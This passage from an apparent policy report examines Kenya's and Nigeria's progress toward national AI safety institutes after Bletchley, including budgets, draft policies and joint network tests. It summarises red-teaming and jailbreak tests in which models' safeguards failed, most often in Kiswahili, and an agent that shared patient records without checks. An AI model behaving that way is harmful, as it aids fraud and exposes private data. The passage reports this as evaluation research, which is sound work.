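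How Kenya got its seat is unclear. Signing the summit texts can't be the whole explanation, because Nigeria and Rwanda signed the same ones and did not join. Founding membership didn't match the list of signatories to the Seoul Statement of Intent either, since it left out Germany and Italy, which had signed, and included Kenya, which had not. One plausible reason is the members' stated aim of including countries "at all levels of development", which would have lacked credibility without a member from a poorer region. If so, Kenya's seat reflects the other members' needs as much as anything Kenya had done, and is weak evidence of the government's intentions at home.

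Kenya had some earlier AI policy work to build on. A government taskforce had reported on blockchain and AI in 2019. The National Digital Master Plan for 2022 to 2032 called for an AI strategy covering areas such as safety, standards and evaluation tools. In April 2024 the Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for organisations that develop or use AI. Some Kenyan officials were therefore interested in evaluating AI before the Bletchley summit, but none of this work included a plan for a body to do it, so Kenya was at stage 0 when it joined the network.

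### One line in the 2025 strategy

William Kabogo, the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for information, communications and the digital economy, launched a five-year national AI strategy in Nairobi on 27 March 2025. His ministry's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is a plan to make the country a regional leader in AI research and innovation. Most of it concerns data centres, data, skills, start-ups and investment.

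The drafters mention the Bletchley Declaration twice, both times as background from abroad. In a survey of world politics, they list it beside the G7's Hiroshima principles as an example of international collaboration. In a survey of foreign law, they say it came out of the British summit and supports identifying risks and basing policy on them. They do not mention that Kenya signed it or belongs to the network. They come closest in a list of national strengths, where they credit the government with "participation and ratification of global events and issues on AI" but name no event.

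The national strategy's omission of the signature counts against a strong version of the process view, because officials who wanted an institute had an obvious opportunity to cite it there. The signature may still have had some influence, since officials can act on contacts and ideas from a summit without citing its declaration. But a claim that the signature mattered in Kenya needs other evidence.

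The strategy lists three projects under its objective on "risk and safety frameworks". The ministry plans to write local ethical and safety standards for AI, apply them through conformity assessments and safety audits, and "develop a national AI risk and safety institute". The strategy sets no date, budget, host organisation or duties for the institute. The ministry measures progress on the whole objective by counting the ethics and safety policies and regulations that the government adopts, so it could report success without opening the institute.

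The ministry was more specific about other projects. It wants three data centres and a semiconductor plant within five years, an online toolkit for 500 start-ups, and training for at least 1,000 potential investors. *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reviewed all these projects and said only that Kenya would "potentially" develop the safety institute, which is a fair reading of how firm the promise was.

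Independent testing had some support inside Kenya. The drafters interviewed government representatives and development partners, and several said that the country needed platforms for testing AI and that someone should define AI safety for the Global South. In an online survey with responses from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, people strongly favoured independent bodies to oversee AI and evaluate AI projects. The drafters also reviewed the African Union's continental strategy and summarised it as proposing certification bodies and tests of AI systems before use.

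A Kenyan official who wanted a testing body in early 2025 could therefore have taken the idea from Britain, the African Union or the ministry's own survey. The name "safety institute" almost certainly came from abroad, because governments began using it for such bodies only in late 2023. The network's launch in San Francisco might have prompted the line in the strategy. But the strategy came out just four months later, after workshops, interviews, town halls and two rounds of validation, so much of the drafters' work probably predates the launch.

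### What the Ksh152 billion covers

The ministry put the strategy's implementation budget at 152 billion Kenyan shillings, or about $1.19 billion (Kimani, 2025, *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*). CIPIT described this as money the government had allocated through 2030, half of it for AI infrastructure.

"Allocated" is probably too strong a word for the Ksh152 billion, which seems better treated as an estimate of what the plan would cost. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, called the sum an implementation cost and wrote that the government had not yet fully resolved how to finance it. The strategy contains no costings, and the ministry hopes to attract much of the investment from private companies, pension funds and foreign partners.

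Neither the strategy nor CIPIT's review assigns any of this sum to the safety institute. Half is for infrastructure, which leaves roughly Ksh76 billion for data, research, skills, governance and everything else. The American institute had $10 million in 2024, which is less than 1% of the full amount. Kenya's government could afford a similar institute if it raised even a modest part of the total, so the lack of a budget line suggests that the institute was not a priority in 2025.

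The ministry wrote that Kenya's AI sector relies heavily on international organisations and private companies for funding, and described the lack of government-funded AI research as a critical gap. A Kenyan safety institute might well start on a foreign grant for the same reason. It would reach stage 4 if the grant arrived and it hired technical staff, but it would then depend on the donor's continued interest.

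In 2025 the government announced the first large programme to follow the strategy, a project to teach AI skills to 100,000 public servants. It planned to share the approach with 37 other African countries. Some of the public servants may later buy AI systems more carefully, but the programme was not designed to train people to evaluate advanced models.

### A proposed regulator and a Cabinet committee

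Three more proposals for overseeing AI took shape in 2026, and only one includes a testing body. The earliest was the Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu. It would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner to monitor risks, develop policy, advise the government and enforce compliance, according to CIO Africa. The accounting firm EY (2026) described the commissioner as independent and the approach as risk-based, with extra duties for people who develop or use high-risk systems.

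The commissioner would be a regulator and would need evidence about how AI systems behave. The office could employ testers to get that evidence or rely on documents that companies supply. Creating it would therefore give Kenya a safety institution, in the sense of the six stages, only if the commissioner also hired technical staff to evaluate advanced AI.

Nyamu's Bill also came earlier than the ministry had intended. In its strategy, the ministry planned to start with a national policy and "soft" regulation, and to write an AI law only as the technology matured in Kenya. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that a Senate committee had taken a similar view and recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill. That leaves the draft policy as the main route to an institute.

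On 30 June 2026, at a meeting chaired by President William Ruto, the Cabinet set up a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes its job as steering the national strategy, coordinating policy across government and making Kenya a regional leader in responsible AI. Capital FM's *Govt Unveils AI Committee to Steer National Strategy* (2026) emphasises innovation, productivity, jobs and better public services. The committee is also supposed to put safeguards in place, but it is a group of ministers and cannot test AI models itself.

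The committee could still help the institute by settling disputes between ministries over mandates and resources, as CIPIT expects it to do. Any new technical body would face such disputes. The decision also shows how quickly the government can create a body when its leaders want one. A Cabinet decision is enough for stage 3, so ministers could have set up the institute at the same meeting, at least on paper.

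### The proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute

The ministry released the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy three weeks later. Public consultation began on 21 July 2026, according to the *Kenya* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. The draft covers AI and technologies such as blockchain, robotics and quantum computing, and contains the most complete plan so far for a testing body.

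The Kenya AI Safety Institute, or KAISI, would be an "independent technical centre of excellence", as Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* reported. It would have four tasks:

- **Model testing** means running an AI model on chosen problems to find out what it can do and how reliably it does it.
- **Red-teaming** means attacking a system on purpose, for example by trying to trick it into giving dangerous help.
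- **Benchmarking** means scoring different systems on the same set of tasks so that evaluators can compare them.
- **Incident tracking** means recording failures and harms after people have started using a system.

Model testing and red-teaming are the core of the British institute's work, so the mandate is much closer to the network's idea of an institute than the single line in the 2025 strategy was. The choice of tasks suggests that someone involved in the drafting knew what the existing institutes do.

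The Star (2026), another Kenyan newspaper, described a rather different job for the institute, which would assess high-risk AI systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before organisations deploy them widely. Most frontier evaluations do not work this way. A bank's credit-scoring software could be high-risk in this sense even though it is far less capable than a frontier model.

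Both accounts can be right, but the two jobs need different resources. An institute that checks every high-risk system before deployment would need legal powers, deadlines and enough staff to keep up with the systems that banks, hospitals and ministries deploy. An institute that red-teams frontier models could be smaller, but it would need more computing power and the cooperation of developers in the United States or China. A new institute with little money probably could not do both well, so the ministry would have to choose which to start with.

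Under the draft, organisations would have two years to complete a risk assessment of AI systems they already use, and three years if those systems are high-risk, according to the Kenyan business site Khusoko. New systems would have to comply once supporting regulations come into force. The largest wave of assessments would therefore come some time after the government adopts the policy, which would give an institute some time to grow. The draft also covers private AI assurance providers, so they might do much of the checking while the institute sets the methods.

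The ministry's draft policy also extends to foreign providers whose systems people use or rely on in Kenya, even if the provider never aimed its service at the Kenyan market, according to Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at Bowmans in Nairobi. This could give the institute a reason to ask a foreign developer for access to a model. It is unclear whether a large American or Chinese company would agree, since Kenya is a small part of its business.

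### Legal form, money and place in government

Because "centre of excellence" is not a legal form, a body with that title could be a state corporation, a unit in the ministry or a project at a university, each with a different degree of independence. CIPIT describes the planned National AI and Other Emerging Technologies Council, which would coordinate the policy, as statutory, meaning that parliament would create it by law. Published descriptions of the draft contain no similar detail about the institute's legal basis.

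The funding is equally unclear. Khusoko mentions "new funding mechanisms" for the policy as a whole but gives no amount and no share for testing. Techpoint Africa reports no budget or staff numbers for the institute and no connection with the international network. The draft may address some of these points in passages that journalists left out. Still, a firm budget or a formal role in the network would have been worth reporting, and nobody seems to have reported either.

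The institute also attracted less attention than the rest of the draft. CIPIT lists a steering committee, the council, a secretariat in the ministry and technical working groups as parts of the planned structure, but not the institute. Khusoko doesn't mention it, and neither do Issaias and Khaoma, who write for companies that would have to comply. These observers apparently saw it as a minor part of a long policy on economic growth and digital sovereignty.

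By December 2026, Kenya had one working political committee and several proposed bodies. Only one of them has testing as its main task.

| Body | Origin | Main task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Commissioner | Senator Nyamu's Bill, 2026 | Regulate AI and enforce compliance | Proposed; a Senate committee advised against proceeding |
| Standing Cabinet Committee on AI | Cabinet decision, 30 June 2026 | Steer the strategy and coordinate ministries | Created |
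| National AI and Other Emerging Technologies Council | Draft policy, July 2026 | Set direction and coordinate the policy | Proposed |
| Kenya AI Safety Institute | Strategy of 2025 and draft policy of 2026 | Test AI systems and track incidents | Proposed |

Adopting the policy would not by itself create the institute. Issaias and Khaoma point out that the draft is a roadmap for later laws and imposes no legally binding obligations. Kenya would still have to found the institute through a law, an order or a Cabinet decision, and then find money for it.

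### What the draft adds for Kenya

Much of the draft deals with problems that the Bletchley negotiators barely discussed. Kenya is a centre for data annotation and content moderation, where workers label training data and remove harmful material. The ministry proposes binding duties of care towards these workers, including transparent pay benchmarks, mental health support and protection from exposure to harmful content. People would also have a right to know when they are dealing with an automated system, and a human would have to oversee high-risk decisions about their legal rights, health or public benefits.

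Other parts of the draft could help evaluators directly. Techpoint Africa describes a planned programme to build shared datasets in Kiswahili and other Kenyan languages. Testers need such data to check whether a model's answers and safeguards work as well in Kiswahili as in English. A separate programme would give researchers, start-ups and public bodies affordable access to computing power, and an institute could presumably use it too. The ministry also plans a public register of AI systems in government, which testers could use to decide which systems to examine first.

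The draft fits Acharya's idea of localisation fairly well. It keeps the core of the imported norm, that the state should be able to check AI systems itself, and attaches it to aims Kenyan officials already had, including sovereignty. Techpoint Africa describes the ministry's goal as turning Kenya from a recipient of technology into a producer, evaluator and regulator of it. An official who cares little about frontier risks may still support a Kenyan laboratory for the sake of sovereignty, which makes the institute easier to defend in a budget debate.

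### A dispute about the consultation

The *Call for Comments* (2026) from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy invited the public to send written views on the draft by 4 August 2026. The two-week window was short for such a broad policy. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported on 28 July that Kabogo had promoted the exercise himself and told Kenyans that their ideas would influence how the country governs AI.

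An official later gave a conflicting account. Emmanuel Kata, secretary of the government's ICT Security Directorate, spoke at a meeting at Daystar University in Nairobi that September. According to The Standard, he said that officials were still validating the draft, and that public participation would begin once the Principal Secretary (the ministry's top civil servant) and the Cabinet Secretary had approved it (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*).

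The July account is much better supported. The ministry's notice included an address for submissions, a template and a deadline. John Tanui, the Principal Secretary whose approval Kata said was still pending, had already urged people to comment. *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* (Kambua, 2026) describes a detailed submission made in August by CIPESA, a digital policy group for East and Southern Africa. The submission asked for stronger human rights protections and closer alignment with regional and international AI frameworks.

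Kata may have been describing a revised draft or another round of consultation that the ministry planned, or he may have been using an old timetable. In any of these cases, the policy was unfinished in September, and apparently still was in December. The Senate committee wanted legislation to wait for a national policy, which would make little sense if the government had already adopted one.

Digital Policy Alert dates the first step in the policy's development to 18 November 2025, so the process had lasted just over a year by early December 2026. Kenya's institute was still only a proposal at that point, more than three years after the Bletchley summit.

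### British support for the drafting

Britain helped Kenya write the policy. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that the ministry held the opening workshop in Nairobi with UK International Development, the British government's aid arm, and KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network. KICTANet then became the lead implementing partner. According to iAfrica, the British High Commission in Nairobi supported the process through its governance and digital transformation work, as part of a wider UK-Kenya partnership on responsible AI.

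Britain had supported the earlier 2025 strategy, in which Tanui thanked Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office along with German, EU and Canadian funders. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, thus helped with both documents in which Kenya proposed a safety institute. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, it was still acting as a norm entrepreneur.

British support does not show that British officials wrote the passage on the institute. Several donors backed the strategy, and a committee from different sectors developed the policy. Britain also had its own reasons to work with Kenya on digital matters, and might have done so without any summit. The strategy does not mention Kenya's signature, but British support gives the process view a route by which ideas from Bletchley could have reached the Kenyan ministry.

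The meeting at Daystar University is a smaller example of this. Participants discussed the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its lead writer, Carina Prunkl, was named at the meeting, and the British High Commissioner spoke of the two countries' partnership on the international AI safety agenda. So Kenyan officials heard about the latest evidence on frontier risks while their ministry was revising a policy on those risks.

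KICTANet could become what Acharya called an insider proponent. A Kenyan organisation with its own members and reputation can defend an institute after a donor leaves. KICTANet would be in a weaker position if critics saw the policy as a British project, which is easy to imagine given the draft's emphasis on sovereignty.

### An African initiative and an agreement with Anthropic

Thigo has also promoted AI safety beyond Kenya. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported in September that discussions had gained momentum after Presidents Ruto and Emmanuel Macron of France held a session on the subject at the France-Africa Summit in Nairobi. A regional initiative could suit Kenya because African governments could share evaluators and language data that few of them could afford alone. It could also give the government a second leading role before it has built anything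 at home.

Later that month Kenya signed a Joint Declaration with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) described it as a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications. Days before the signing, Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on threats.

An agreement with a frontier developer could help with testing in a way that a summit declaration cannot. Evaluators learn more about a model if the company gives them early access and technical support, and a future Kenyan institute would have little power to demand either. However, a general framework for cooperation does not guarantee such access. Kenya's evaluators could also become less independent if they relied on Anthropic for training, tools and access, so they would need firm rules for testing Anthropic's own models.

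### Stage 2, and a modest case for the process view

Kenya is at stage 2. The 2025 strategy took it to stage 1, and the draft policy took it to stage 2 by giving a named institute specific tasks. By early December 2026, no law, decree, Cabinet decision or ministerial order had created the institute. Kenya gained its seat in the network and took part in the network's joint model tests without an institute, so neither changes its stage.

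The order of events fits the modest form of the process view. Before Bletchley, Kenyan planners had written about evaluation tools but not about a body to use them. Kenya proposed an institute after joining the network, and the proposal became more specific after months of drafting with British support. Contact with foreign institutes and officials probably mattered more than the signature, which the strategy does not mention. Kenya might have proposed an institute even without signing, because there was domestic demand for testing.

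Considerable evidence still supports the symbolic view. After two years in the network, Kenya had announced no budget, director or technical staff for an institute, while its leaders had gained a founding membership, a regional initiative and an agreement with a famous AI company. The ministry proposed the same institute in 2025 and again in 2026, which could be the kind of repeated promise that Meyer and Rowan described. But the second proposal is much more detailed than the first. Kenya already had its seat without an institute, so a government that wanted only the prestige had little reason to publish a list of tasks that critics could later hold it to.

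Local priorities explain the content of the draft better than either of the other views. Kenyan concerns about bias, languages, data workers and dependence on foreign technology appear throughout it, and the institute would address several of them. But local priorities do not explain why the ministry chose a safety institute when it could have given the same work to the Bureau of Standards or the data protection commissioner. The influence of the network and of Britain seems more likely to explain that choice.

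Kenya took almost 33 months after Bletchley to reach stage 2, or about 16 months per stage. At that pace, it would create the institute in late 2027 and have it funded and staffed in early 2029, about a year before the strategy expires. The first firm sign of progress would be a budget line for the institute. Kenya's financial year begins in July, so the next regular chance for one is the 2027/28 budget.

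## Testing, staff and money: what signatories can actually do

Kenya's government may ask for money for an institute in its next budget. How much it needs depends on what it wants to test. A few people with one good computer can learn a lot about a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. They can do much less with a closed model unless its developer helps. Kenya has already contributed to two international tests without an institute, and its experience offers some evidence of which parts of the work a signatory can do now.

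### From a question to a result

Take a ministry that wants to know whether a popular chatbot will help criminals defraud Kiswahili speakers. Its test would have six steps:

1. Officials choose a question and decide what they would do with the answer, such as warning banks or refusing to buy the product.
2. Testers write prompts, perhaps several hundred requests for scam messages mixed with innocent requests that resemble them. If the model works as an agent, taking actions with software tools, they also build imitation tools such as a fake email account.
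3. They get access to the model by downloading it or by sending prompts to the developer's servers.
4. They run the prompts, which takes computing power. Several runs are better than one, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.
5. Graders read the answers and decide which are harmful. A second AI model can act as a judge and mark thousands of answers quickly, but people have to check its marks.
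6. Someone who understands both the method and the country works out what the results mean and explains them to the minister.

Most of this work depends on people, and Kenyans are better placed than foreign testers to choose the scams, write the Kiswahili text and grade the answers. Small teams are more likely to be held back by a lack of access and computing power.

Open-weight models solve much of the access problem. Testers can run them on their own machines, repeat tests and study what happens inside the model. *The African Trust Safety LLM Challenge* reports that contestants in a competition to break the safeguards of African-language models needed no cloud computing because two teams had published compressed versions of the weights.

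Some useful evaluations are cheap. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa. In one, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used high-end processors for about 20 hours to study speech recognition. In another, a South African team worked on university computers and ordinary paid cloud services, with no outside funding. But these projects tested fairly small models on narrow tasks, and the largest open-weight models need far more powerful machines. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, argue that scarce computing makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models. They cite an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

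A small team can test a closed model after its release by paying for ordinary access or using free credits from the developer. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in six African languages this way. But these testers see only the prompts and answers, and the company can cut off their access. Adan and colleagues found no credit programme that offered long-term access with automatic renewal.

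Testers need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model before release, study its internal workings or try a version without safeguards. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an interview in which the American institute's director said all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with the institute on testing. The developers made those commitments voluntarily to the government of their largest market, and few Global South signatories have comparable influence over these companies.

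### The network's three joint tests

The network had published three joint testing exercises by October 2026. Its members ran them mainly to improve their testing methods, so the scores are only a rough guide to how safe the models were.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Size of the test | Lead countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 14 | Three benchmarks | United States, Britain, Singapore |
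| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | 10 | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | Singapore, Japan, Britain |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models in the fraud and data-leak tests, one open-weight and one closed | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Singapore, Britain |

In the pilot, the American institute gave the model a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The testers also used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to help make members' tools work together, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

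The second exercise was much larger. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) first appeared on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The English set had just under 700 prompts in five categories of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's.

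Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though English did worse than some other languages on privacy. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In a common failure, a model began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway, and the AI judge often marked such answers as acceptable.

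The third exercise tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with a separate strand on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted a task as passed if the agent handled it safely, for example by refusing to find a fake passport. In the fraud and leak tests, the larger, closed model passed about 46% of tasks on average across languages and the smaller, open-weight one about 23%. Both rates are well below those for ordinary conversation in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. Some failures were technical. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

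### What Kenya contributed

The pilot report names only its three leads, so Kenya's part in it, if any, is unknown. In the second exercise, Kenyans graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. Singapore ran the tests and wrote the grading guide.

The Kenyan graders found faults that would be hard to catch without knowing the language. One answer contained both a refusal to reveal a secret word and the word itself. Others drifted into English or repeated the question. The AI judge also made mistakes, such as classifying an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as no refusal.

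Kenya did more in the third exercise. It wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and impersonation, and built the simulated tools for them. Of the countries that did not lead the exercise, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Kenyans translated the full set of tasks into Kiswahili, graded the results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform.

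The agents passed 35% of the Kiswahili tasks, compared with about 40% in English. When the user's request was openly malicious, they passed only 23%. Even the better model agreed to share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

The two AI judges disagreed with the Kenyan graders on about 40% of the Kiswahili results. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Across languages, the judges were usually more lenient than people. If the human graders were mostly right, an institute relying on AI judges alone would have misjudged a large share of these cases. The Kenyans' work was therefore necessary, although other countries had designed most of the test.

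Both papers attribute the Kiswahili sections to "Kenya AISI", but Kenya's government had not created an institute. Judging by the order of the contributors' names, Angela Kinuthia, Jean Wangari, Michael Michie and Stephanie Kasaon did Kenya's share of the work. Neither paper gives their employers. Segun and colleagues list Kasaon, one of their co-authors, under an organisation called AI Action Lab.

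Adan and colleagues credit "Kenya AISI" with a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years. But Segun and colleagues found in August 2025 that no African country had a dedicated safety institute or office, and the July 2026 draft policy still only proposed one, so "Kenya AISI" was probably a convenient name for a small group that represented the country. The group shows that Kenya can find capable evaluators, but not that the government pays any of them.

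Of the network's ten members, only Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Both may have agreed to specialise in languages, or the reports may have left out some of their work. Still, nothing in the public record shows that Kenya could have repeated the tests by itself.

The joint papers also do not report Kenyan results for identifiable systems, so a minister in Nairobi could not use either paper to choose between two products. Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not say which scores belong to which. Seah and colleagues do not name the models in the fraud and leak tests.

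Kenya was also ahead of its neighbours before it signed anything. The Global Index on Responsible AI collected evidence from November 2021 to November 2023 and found activity on safety, accuracy and reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Kenya was the only one with evidence in all three of the index's categories: government frameworks, government actions and the work of other organisations. This is a fairly clear sign of a selection effect, because Kenya, the African country that got furthest into the network, had already done the most when the summits began.

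No other Global South signatory has a recorded role in any of the three exercises. The network ran tests in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute, and Australia wrote the Mandarin analysis of the agents. The language tests in the second and third exercises did not cover Portuguese, Indonesian or any indigenous Nigerian language. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria therefore got little direct information about how safeguards work in languages many of their citizens use.

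### Why advising on a report is not testing

Participation was much wider in the International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025. Independent experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it, and an advisory panel gave feedback on drafts. Thirty governments each nominated a panel member, including all twelve Global South signatories of the Bletchley Declaration. The EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) also nominated one each.

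A panel member reads and comments on accounts of experiments that other people have run, and the writers decide what goes into the text. A government doesn't need computers, access to models or graders to nominate a member, so a country could have an excellent representative on the panel even if nobody at home is able to test a chatbot.

Officials in a country without a laboratory can still use the report to see which risks are backed by good evidence. Segun and colleagues used its three headings (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) to organise their account of the dangers in Africa. But all twelve signatories nominated someone, so taking part doesn't show which of them were serious about testing.

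### Budgets and staff

Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. For most signatories, this is a more realistic comparison than Britain's £100 million and dozens of researchers.

A safety institute the size of Canada's would cost about 3% of what Kenya's national AI strategy is estimated to cost each year, but Kenya has announced no money for an institute. India is the signatory most likely to have a separate safety budget, because it has announced its own institute.

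The third exercise gives a rough idea of how many staff members could spare. Adan and colleagues estimate from the list of authors that Australia supplied 14 people, Singapore 12, Britain 11, Canada nine, Kenya four and Japan three. These contributors were not necessarily full-time staff. Kenya's team was larger than Japan's, which suggests that a government can take a useful part in joint work with only a handful of people, though it has to keep them employed if they are to work between exercises.

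Project money makes continuous testing difficult. All twelve projects in the study by Adan and colleagues ran on temporary resources, such as grants, company credits or resources available only during a joint exercise. None secured the combination of computing power, permanent staff and a multi-year mandate that would let a team test each new model as it came out. Funding even five salaries through Kenya's national budget would probably help the country more than a larger one-off grant.

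### The $3.8 million pledge

When the network was launched in November 2024, the United States announced that USAID, its foreign aid agency, would designate $3.8 million that fiscal year for safe and responsible AI in partner countries. The money was to support capacity building, the use of AI, and research, including on the risks of AI-generated images, audio and text. It was not specifically for safety institutes, and the announcement did not set aside a share for Kenya.

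Two months later the new Trump administration froze most foreign aid. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. The agency stopped running foreign assistance on 1 July, with three months of the fiscal year left, and the State Department took over the remaining programmes. It is unclear whether any of the $3.8 million had reached a partner country by then, or whether the State Department kept the commitment.

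The pledge was small beside Britain's spending, but it equalled more than a third of the American institute's $10 million. For a country starting with four evaluators, even part of it could have paid for several years of work. At Bletchley and in San Francisco the members promised to include developing countries, but an election in one member country was enough to put this pledge, the most concrete offer of money, in doubt. That weakens a hopeful version of the process view, in which rich members help poorer ones build institutions once they are in the network.

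### The case for pooled testing

Countries with little money may do better to share an institute. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, warned that it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to join the network. They suggested that regional institutes could represent many countries and joint funding could support members without enough resources. CSIS likewise expected shared work to bring economies of scale by reducing duplicated research.

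The argument for joint testing is strong where countries face the same risk from the same model, because two governments gain little by each paying to discover it. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could share one set of Kiswahili test prompts. A group of governments would also be more likely than any one of them to persuade an American or Chinese developer to give their testers early access.

African researchers and officials have made several proposals of this kind. Segun and colleagues want a single African AI Safety Institute and test sets in more than 25 African languages. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) suggests starting with a temporary working group under the Africa AI Council. At a discussion in February 2026, Kenya's technology envoy, Thigo, told African governments to "stop competing", according to Digital Watch's *Toward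 Collective Action* (2026). At the same event, Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town announced an initiative to share processors and cloud platforms among African universities.

Some pooled testing already happens outside government. For the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks on AI models in African languages and mixtures of languages. The organisers kept 4,216 that they could verify and reproduce, about one in ten. Volunteers can evidently produce many attacks, but someone has to check them, and a shared institute could employ people to do that.

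Pooling also has drawbacks. Companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if it will share the results with many governments. Some findings, such as a working method for a cyberattack, are too sensitive to share widely. And African governments would have to negotiate a regional institute's host, budget and testing priorities.

A regional institute might also leave most members dependent on whoever runs it, a problem Adan and colleagues call a "control gap". In their account, Kenya gained more say over the content of the tests between the second and third exercises but never controlled the computers, the scoring rules or the right to repeat the work. A regional institute in Nairobi or Cape Town could leave its smaller members in the same position. To prevent this, Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead at least one part of a joint test, have direct access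 to the models and computing power, and be free to publish separately and reuse the data. Governments could write these terms into a regional agreement at little cost.

For most African signatories, the best use of scarce money is probably a shared laboratory and a few evaluators in each national government. The laboratory would buy the processors, run the models and negotiate with developers. The national staff would choose questions, grade answers in local languages and advise their own ministries about what to buy or regulate. Sharing a laboratory makes less sense for larger countries such as India and Brazil, which have enough people and distinct enough languages to justify their own.

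A regional institute should count as testing capacity for every government that helps to pay for it and can ask it for a test.

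## Nigeria and Rwanda: national AI bodies and their safety mandates

Nigeria and Rwanda were the other two African governments at Bletchley. Like Kenya, both later signed the Seoul ministerial statement and the Paris statement, but neither became a founding member of the network. Nigeria founded its national AI centre in 2020, and Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National AI Agency in June 2026. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly assigned a national AI body to evaluate advanced models.

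### What Nigeria took from Bletchley

In April 2024, Nigeria's ministry for the digital economy gathered about 120 experts for a four-day workshop to write a national AI strategy. The ministry produced a draft that August. Its minister, Bosun Tijani, announced the strategy's launch in Lagos in April 2025, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025). The final text, which covers 2025 to 2029, came out in September 2025.

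The August draft of the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), from Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy, mentions the Bletchley Declaration in a survey of what the country had already done on AI. It says Nigeria signed the declaration, "committing to AI development that mitigates risk", and also cites another commitment, an American-led agreement on making AI secure by design. Buza and Taha's *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (2026) found that the final strategy still refers to the declaration, alongside UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the American government's AI risk management framework.

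Unlike Kenyan officials, Nigerian officials mentioned their country's signature in a draft national plan. The draft uses it mainly as a credential, though someone who wanted a testing body could have used it to argue for one.

The strategy's three main objectives are economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership. Its safety proposals consist of rules and advice. *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists national AI principles, guidelines for responsible development, a regulatory body and a risk management framework. The government also plans a High-Level AI Ethics Expert Group. A regulator could employ testers, and a risk framework can help companies identify risks, but neither proposal is a plan for a public team that evaluates models.

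The Nigerian ministry had already included an AI strategy in its general plan of October 2023, the month before the Bletchley summit, so Nigeria would almost certainly have had a strategy without signing the declaration. The declaration may have influenced some of the strategy's wording on risk.

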